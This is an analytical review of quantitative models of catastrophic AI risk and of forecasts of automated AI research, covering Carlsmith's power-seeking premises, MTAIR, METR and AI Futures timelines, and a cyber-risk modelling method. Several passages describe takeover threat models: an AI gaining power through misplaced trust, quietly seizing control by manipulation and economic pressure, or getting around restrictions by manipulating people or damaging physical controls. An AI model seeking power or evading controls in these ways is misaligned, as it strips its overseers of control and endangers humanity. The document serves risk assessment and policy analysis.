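In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the question into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

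| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
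| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he changed his mind about.

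When he assigned low and high values to all six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Progress in AI since 2021 mainly affects the first two premises. If both were certain, his figures for the other four would give a probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about premises 3 to 5, which concern how hard the systems are to control and how well people respond when control fails.

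### Whether a long chain biases the answer

Critics of such chains suspect that they produce low numbers whatever the subject. Carlsmith discusses three versions of the complaint.

People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they can set the probabilities of later premises too low. Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, each with a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. If the two cases are equally likely, each step on its own has a 50% chance. A forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%, but the true figure is 41%, the average of the chances that both steps happen in the hard case (81%) and the easy case (1%). The forecaster should have used 82% for the second step, because the first step happening is strong evidence that AI is hard to control. If Carlsmith made a milder version of this mistake, and premises 4 and 5 should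 be 80% and 60%, his total would be about 9.5%.

People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the overall probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there is no strong incentive to build one. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his figure a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind.

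He replies that a short argument can hide steps that must all happen, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. He also tried a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. Giving the two versions to different people would be more informative.

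In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the direction of the argument. He thinks catastrophe is the default outcome and that many things must go right to avoid it. If survival required six successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. His own figures imply about 77% by 2070.

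Carlsmith's chain lists the steps to catastrophe and Soares's lists the steps to survival, but both would give the same estimate of risk if a forecaster filled them in consistently. In practice, people tend to give middling probabilities to unfamiliar steps, and multiplying several of these produces a small number. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome is broken into steps. An official who sees only one chain has no way to notice this.

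### A map of the disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to include the reasons behind such numbers. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They started from a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn in 2019 to show where AI researchers disagreed.

The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a much larger diagram. It begins with analogies, such as what human evolution suggests about machine intelligence. Other parts cover the routes to AI that matches people across most tasks, how quickly such AI might improve, and whether training can produce systems that pursue goals of their own. The last parts deal with what different kinds of safety research could achieve and how humans might lose control.

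One path through the diagram starts with whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals, which researchers disagree about. The answer affects whether the AI is likely to modify itself or design successors. That affects how fast its abilities might grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Two people can use the diagram to find where in this reasoning they disagree, whereas Carlsmith's premises contain only the end result.

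The team built the MTAIR map in Analytica, a program in which users draw variables as boxes, connect them with arrows, and can run Monte Carlo simulations of the whole diagram. An arrow in the map means that learning about one variable should change one's estimate of another, but not necessarily that the first causes the second. This limits the map's use for policy, because an official who wants to know what a safeguard would do needs to know about causes.

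The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and their confidence in them, then calculate results for different groups of experts. For instance, it wanted to see how the value of a line of safety research would change if computer hardware improved faster. But experts used the same terms in different ways, so those asked when human-level AI would arrive might be answering different questions. The team therefore designed an exercise in which experts sort cards bearing technical terms into groups and explain their choices. The team had tried the exercise only internally when it described it.

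### How far the numbers got

Members of the project later published a working calculation built around Carlsmith's six premises instead of the large map. It has about 150 components, including sliders for the premises, as well as estimates from experts who reviewed his report. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom.

Its added complexity did clear up one confusion. Some analysts had replaced each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a range and found that the typical result fell well below 5%. In the Analytica version, the median fell to about 0.75% as the ranges widened, so greater uncertainty about AI appeared to reduce the risk.

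In the two-step example, suppose each step's probability is still either 10% or 90%, but the two are now unrelated. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, well below the 25% that comes from multiplying the two averages, but their mean is still 25%. A decision maker who weighs outcomes by their probability needs the mean, so the lower median is no reason to worry less. With Soares's chain of successes, wider ranges would instead lower the median chance of survival and make AI seem more dangerous.

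The calculation treats the six ranges as unrelated, although the project's members doubted this. In the earlier version of the example, a shared cause raised the mean from 25% to 41%. A link between the premises could therefore matter more than the width of the ranges, and the software includes no estimate of such a link.

The project's most useful criticism of Carlsmith's model came from a workshop where research fellows discussed several ways AI might take over. In one, people give a system more and more power because it seems trustworthy, and it gains its resources legally. In another, it takes control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. The fellows found that premise 4, which specifies $1 trillion of damage, fit some of these scenarios awkwardly. They were also unsure whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

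A quiet takeover could occur without satisfying premise 4. Someone who interprets that premise strictly will leave such takeovers out of their estimate, much as people overlook the missing branches of a fault tree, while someone who interprets it loosely will include them. The two may then give different numbers without disagreeing about AI. Carlsmith's three-premise version avoids this problem by merging premises 4 and 5, so the coarser model is better here.

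### Changing the structure instead of the numbers

A modeller with experience in health economics made a more general complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. He argued that analysts had worked hard to refine the numbers in AI risk models but had done very little to question their structure. He could find only one published structure, Carlsmith's, and tested the effect of changing one of its assumptions.

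Carlsmith's chain does not model when each step happens. In the modeller's version, three processes run at the same time: the steps towards an AI catastrophe, the search for a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic or an asteroid. Whichever finishes first determines the outcome. He took the probabilities and dates from his own survey of people interested in AI risk. The middle estimates were 2054 to 2057 for an AI catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. In a model that used only those dates, the solution would always come too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and drawing dates from the survey thousands of times took their answers into account.

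The survey answers gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control under the original structure, and 6.7% under the version with the race. The modeller held the probability of each step fixed, so the change came from the timing. Other disasters became more likely, so the total risk to humanity fell by less than 3.1 percentage points. He also sketched a version in which a reliable test lets governments ban unsafe systems before anyone relies on them, which lowered the AI risk further. He was less confident in that version because he did not consider himself an expert on controlling AI.

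A fall of about a third is modest compared with the range of 1% to 40% that Carlsmith got by changing his inputs, so it does not support the claim that structure matters more than numbers. More drastic structural changes, such as Soares's reversal, might support it. The race model is useful because it can represent the benefit of a delay, which Carlsmith's chain cannot. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. But this benefit follows from assuming that a solution arrives with time. If the solution depends on money, or on experiments with advanced systems, delay might reduce the risk much less. The modeller acknowledges that his version could be simple, compelling and wrong for this reason.

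Trying many structures by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses AI language models to do part of it. Meyer's system turns a written argument into an outline of claims and then into a Bayesian network with probabilities. It processed Carlsmith's argument in minutes, while Meyer says the manual work takes weeks. He describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

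Arguments in prose seldom contain all the numbers such a network needs. Six yes-or-no premises, each depending on all the earlier ones, require 63 probabilities. Carlsmith gives six, because his chain stops as soon as a premise fails. The other 57 would describe what happens after a premise fails, including catastrophes that occur anyway. Software that filled these in would be inventing them, so it is probably most useful for quickly drawing several structures for people to debate.

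### A minimum amount of detail

Some questions about AI may require a far more detailed model than any of these. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that a machine pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain to be useful for testing an argument for it.

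They start with an example in which Alice points a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob can't settle this with a model in which the Moon stands still, however accurate it is in other ways. A useful model can leave out a lot of physics, but it must include the Moon's motion and the length of the trip.

They argue that people cannot specify their values perfectly, and that a machine with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take apart the world for resources. They add that humans need that world to survive, and that a powerful enough machine could get around any restrictions. Each step implies a requirement for the model. It cannot represent harm as a labelled button, because that would remove the difficulty of defining harm. The machine must be able to dismantle nearly anything, and human extinction must be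 a possible outcome. The machine must also have some way around restrictions, such as other agents to manipulate or physical controls to damage. Finally, whoever built the model must have intended it to describe reality.

Familiar test environments fail at least one of these requirements. A boat-racing game, for example, has no outcome in which humanity dies out. The real world meets them all, but nobody can prove what the best strategy in it would be. Each requirement makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model meeting all of them might be impossible to solve. Experiments might be the only alternative, and they could require building the dangerous machine. The risk could therefore be real but "invisible" to current scientific methods.

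They have not shown that such a model is impossible, and they allow that someone might split the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. Their test does clarify what Carlsmith's chain can do. The chain records how convincing he finds each step, but it cannot be used to test whether his argument is right because it does not model a machine, a goal or any restrictions. MTAIR's map records the arguments in more detail, but it is also a model of opinions, so neither can replace evidence about how AI systems behave.

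### Two numbers in place of one

Carlsmith might have assigned a premise a 40% probability because he had strong evidence on both sides or because he had hardly any. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes using Dempster–Shafer theory to show the difference.

Suppose a die has six sides and you have seen three, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports rolling a star, which is 1/6. Plausibility is the share that does not count against a star, which is 4/6 because two sides are blank. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone who must give a single probability might say 1/3, assuming that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones. Someone else might assume that each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, which gives 5/12. The evidence does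 not favour either assumption, and someone given only one of these numbers could not tell that half the die is hidden.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI gave a 25% chance of catastrophe and a sceptical group gave 0.1%. In his notation, an expert divides 100% between evidence for catastrophe (Belief), evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against. An expert with 25% for and 75% against therefore gives the same 25% probability as one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Plausibility, which is Belief plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. The worried and sceptical groups could even have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe.

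Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. These are good questions and take little effort to ask. The calculations based on the answers are less dependable. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

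An official would also need a rule for acting on the two numbers. For an unfamiliar danger, Belief may be close to zero and Plausibility close to one, so the official could justify almost no precautions by acting on Belief and almost any by acting on Plausibility. The gap between the numbers is more useful for deciding whether to pay for research. If an expert's 25% estimate comes mostly from ignorance, new evidence could change it a lot, whereas an estimate of 25% based on ample evidence will probably change little.

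### Which decisions these models could change

Suppose a government values the loss from an AI catastrophe at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people. (These figures and the ones for the policies are invented.) A research programme that costs $10 billion and would remove a hundredth of the risk is worth funding if the risk is above 0.0125%. Carlsmith, Soares and even Lohn's sceptical group all put the risk higher than that, so a rough estimate is enough to decide whether to fund it. Carlsmith's chain, without further detail, could persuade an official who had assumed that the risk was practically zero.

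A long halt to AI development is a harder case. If it costs $20 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 2.5%, which is within the range over which Carlsmith's estimate varies with his mood. If it removes a third of the risk, it is worthwhile above 0.75%. The decision depends as much on what the halt would achieve as on the size of the risk, and Carlsmith says explicitly that he does not examine interventions. Jackson and colleagues similarly complain that analyses of catastrophic AI risk in general are hard to use directly for setting thresholds or choosing safeguards.

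The chain can still help compare policies if someone estimates how much each policy would change the probability of a premise. Lowering the probability of premise 3 or premise 5 by ten percentage points cuts the total risk by a quarter, while the same reduction in premise 2 cuts it by an eighth. Better methods of control would affect premise 3, and plans for containing a system that has already caused damage would affect premise 5. An official could therefore ask the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report how much each proposal would change the probability of the premise it affects.

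MTAIR's map was better suited to choosing between research programmes, because it includes what each kind of safety research might achieve. Without numbers, it can help a funder see which disagreements a programme addresses, but it cannot rank the programmes. Members of the project pointed to an encouraging precedent in California, where a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with old offshore oil platforms after decades of deadlock. Those organisations had a specific decision to make and could compare the options. The MTAIR team started with the whole debate about AI, and no official was waiting for its answer, so it had no specific decision to help it judge when the map was detailed enough.

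## Forecasts of automated AI research, complex and simplified

Unlike the MTAIR team, people who forecast AI progress are trying to answer a definite question: when will AI take over the work of improving AI? Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI did all of their research, progress could speed up sharply, and governments would have less time to prepare than past trends suggest.

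In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but he thinks a specific one can be worth working through even if it is improbable. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, backed it with a numerical model of when AI would take over coding.

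### The 2025 timelines model

The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as a leading company's best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. Its main input came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a given success rate. In early 2025 the best systems had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. The forecasters assumed that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and each guessed what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years.

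Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to steady doubling and about 40% to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the number of months needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the start. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

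| Target time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months with steady doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With steady doubling, it takes 28 months longer to reach, but on the faster curve it takes only 8 months longer. The full model then shortens all these times, on the assumption that AI will speed up research along the way, and adds a few months for the new system to become cheap.

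### How the curve fixed the answer

A computational physicist who reviewed the code in 2025 concluded that the shape of the curve largely determined the result. If the time horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the faster curve would still reach ten years within 45 months, about 8 months later than it does from 15 minutes. When a Reddit user made this change in the published code, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

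The 10% figure therefore mattered a great deal. At 5%, the faster curve takes 51 months to reach Lifland's target, and at 15% it takes 28. Yet the forecasters offered little evidence for the figure and used the same value in every run. They also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR had published error bars for it. The spread of their Monte Carlo simulation left out uncertainty about one of the most influential inputs. Lifland included that uncertainty in a later version.

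METR's data could not show which curve was right. The physicist fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, with three parameters each, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. He also ran the model backwards, and its equation for AI's effect on research implied that progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was between 3% and 30%.

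The forecasters preferred a more elaborate version with about five extra parameters. It started from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human. But the code used a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand, not this fit, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range the fit produced. Lifland said the fit had informed their estimates, but a reader who saw the chart of benchmark scores would have thought the forecast depended on data much more than it did.

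### Whether a flawed model is better than none

The authors accepted several of these corrections and replied that theirs was the least bad model available. The physicist thought that standard was too low and argued that modellers have to justify each complication. He noted that METR's researchers had declined to fit anything more complex than an exponential curve to so few data points. He also suspected that the technical appendices had helped the story spread; almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks.

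"Least bad" is a comparison with other models, but an official could also have asked the forecasters what they believed. Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, while his model gave December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. By the end of 2025, Lifland thought his 2030 estimate had been closer to the truth than the model's date.

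However, the physicist found the model's infinite time horizon and its error about 2022 because the group had published its code. Nobody could have found such faults in an unexplained judgement. The group fixed some of the faults in its next model. So the flawed model was better than none for people who could examine it, but someone who saw only the date would have done better with Lifland's estimate of 2030 and a wide margin of error.

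### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its replacement, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. The new model has three stages. In the first, AI gradually takes over coding until it can replace all of a company's programmers. In the second, it acquires what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. The third stage covers how fast AI then improves itself. Visitors to the project's website can change the parameters and rerun the forecast. The group says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are guesses.

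With median inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model's date was January 2027 with the faster curve or September 2028 with steady doubling, so the new date was about three to five years later. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
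| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The second row covers corrections to two faults in the old model. It ignored diminishing returns, the tendency of improvements to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. It also overestimated AI's effect on research in the years before full automation, partly because of a bug. About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the model's structure. The group said these changes affected its views more than new evidence about AI did.

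The extra detail did not remove the first model's main weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that one of them could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, is essentially the 10% figure from the first model.

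Much of the added structure is in the second and third stages, where evidence is scarcest. In the median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last, and further progress depends on more computing power. In 38% of runs, the doublings get shorter instead, which could lead to superintelligence quickly. A model that stops at full coding automation cannot distinguish these outcomes. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said he trusted the group's model less on this question than on dates. He did not trust it much on dates either, though he trusted no other single method more.

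### Forecasts that moved toward the present

The forecasters treated the model's output as a starting point. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030 for full coding automation, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

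Nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation, so in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They described a simple version with three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

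The target matters less here than it did for the time horizon, and less than the current speed-up. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. A METR study found a current speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed its staff and found an average of 4, which the group thought was probably too high. A starting speed-up of 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and one of 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

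Lifland and colleagues found that the full model gave similar results to the three-parameter version. They also got similar dates whether they based the full model on time horizons, programmers' speed-up or AI companies' revenue, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. However, the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

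### METR's model with eight parameters

Kwa's model keeps the feedback from automation to research speed and drops most of the rest. He wrote it up after about 15 hours of work. It has two equations:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

The second is a rearranged form of the one METR gives. S is software efficiency, meaning how much an AI developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power. Here "growth rate" means the amount added to S per year. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and a higher β means software becomes harder to improve as it gets better.

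The first equation assumes that people work only on tasks AI cannot do. When AI handles half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when it handles 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. But α is small, and if it is 0.2, a hundred times the labour increases research output only about 2.5 times.

The second equation links capability to automation. The product C × S is called effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v determines how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. METR assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

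The second equation alone gets close to the model's answer. METR assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. The ratio of automated to other tasks is 0.6 at the midpoint of that range, 37.5%, and 99 when AI can do 99% of tasks, so the ratio must grow 165-fold. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million. METR assumes that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the required growth takes 5.7 years, and AI would reach 99% in the autumn of 2031. The date moves to the start of 2029 if 1/v is 1.5, and to the spring of 2034 if it is 4.2.

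The full calculation also allows for slower growth in computing power after 2029, diminishing returns, and AI's contribution to research. METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most runs, research output reaches between 300 and 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

Kwa made several assumptions that delay the date. For example, AI never does quite all of the research in his model, whereas the automated share of coding in the AI Futures Model follows a curve that levels off at 105% and so eventually passes 100%. He also ruled out a faster-than-exponential trend in the time horizon.

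Kwa's sensitivity analysis found that β and v affected the date most and that the other parameters had modest effects. The model's effective dimension, the number of parameters that matter to the result, is therefore probably well below eight. Changing v alone pushes the date past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. A β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034. Kwa concluded that the two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how gains in effective compute translate into automation of real tasks. He also concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications".

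That conclusion is useful to anyone who wants only a rough date, because eight parameters are far easier to check than 33. However, Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values from similar models and from asking around. The agreement between the two models therefore shows that many of the omitted details had little effect on the date, but not that the date is right. He also left out research taste and everything that happens after AI takes over research, so his result doesn't show whether those parts of the larger model are sound.

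### The evidence of late 2026

Kwa could not test his model on past data, because AI did little research before 2025, but later evidence allows a partial test. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were affecting its research. The table shows the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

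| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures bear on the second of Kwa's uncertainties. For the shorter tasks, the ratio of successes to failures rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, or about 6-fold a year. For the longer tasks, it rose about 9-fold a year. In METR's model, which assumes effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the ratio of automated to other tasks grows between 1.8-fold and 5.5-fold a year. The ratio in OpenAI's results therefore grew faster than it would under any value in the assumed range for v, unless effective compute was growing faster than METR assumed.

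The comparison is rough because a success rate doesn't measure the share of all research that AI can do. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give agents, which would exaggerate progress, or started giving them harder ones, which would hide some of it. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. METR's model averages over such differences, but a company whose agents do half of every kind of task is in a different position from one whose agents do all of some kinds and none of others. In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with measures like these, though it still aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

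METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

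This persuaded the AI Futures Project to change its forecast again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% under their most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

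The simplified model would have done little better. It implies that AI multiplies research output by (1 ÷ (1 − f))^α. Since α is at most 0.35, a factor of 1.7 requires AI to be able to do at least 78% of research tasks. Starting from January's 25% to 50%, the model reaches that level by November only if f, v and α are all near the fastest ends of their ranges. The two models gave similar forecasts because they shared assumptions about how quickly automation would advance, and the new evidence suggests that those assumptions were too cautious.

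Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7, and got a median of February 2027 for the automated researcher. The median was later when the runs also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026. Five simpler methods, mostly extrapolations of recent trends, gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less trust than the size of the model suggests, because it comes from the few runs whose inputs Lifland and colleagues had considered improbable. They tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

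The return to 2027 does not show that the first model was right either. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that this average depended mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's effect on research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November the group estimated that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change must be real, but some probably reflects how hard the effect is to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming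 harder to measure.

### Which choices depend on a date

When to start preparations that take years usually depends on the chance that automated AI research arrives early, not on the median forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government could set up a centre to test advanced AI systems. The centre would take two years to build and cost $50 million a year, and once AI research is automated, each year without the centre would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. Waiting a year saves $50 million, but adds a full year of harm if AI research is automated within two years. The government should therefore start now if it thinks the chance of automation within two years is above 5%.

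In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, with a median of 2032. An official planning around that milestone would have started building that December, and later forecasts that moved the median several years earlier would not have changed the decision. For choices like this, the chance of an early date matters most, and the first model's narrow treatment of uncertainty was a more serious fault than its central estimate.

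An official deciding whether to limit computing power needs an estimate of what the limit would achieve. The three-parameter model can't provide one, because its speed-up depends only on time. METR's model can provide a rough one. If computing power had stopped growing in January 2026 while software efficiency kept growing 5-fold a year, the short calculation above would give 9 years instead of 5.7. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. In August the AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading company's training run to its model, partly to study such policies. This extra detail is clearly useful for estimating a limit's effect, though the estimate still depends on how heavily software progress relies on computing power.

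A pause in AI development requires a much more precise date. Pausing several years early could be very expensive, and pausing a few months late might be useless. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown because they expected automated research in 2027. But in July and August, when the group expected it later than that, they had already published proposals for slowing development, so their general advice did not depend on the new date. Their forecasts have moved by a year or more within a few months, which makes them too unstable to schedule a pause by.

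A government or company can instead act on what it observes. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

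A rule like this needs a good measurement rather than a forecast of the date, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well to both sides of 2. The threshold must also be low enough to leave time to act. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which is less time than most laws take to pass. Better access to evidence would help more than a larger model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so officials who have only the published version cannot check how close the company is to its own threshold.

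## Detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Even an official who knows when AI will take over research needs a risk model to estimate how much damage it will do. Some of the most detailed risk models concern cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, built for SaferAI. AI companies mostly rely on rules of the form "if a system can do this, add that safeguard". The team objects that nobody measures risk under such a rule, so nobody can tell how much the safeguard reduces it.

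### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, divide each one into factors, and estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For each factor, they then choose a relevant test of AI ability and ask experts how the factor would change as AI got better at the test. Finally, they combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

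Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to leading states spying. Several involve ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The team favoured common, realistic attacks and kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

Every scenario uses the same formula:

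expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The table shows how it works, with invented figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 | 19% |
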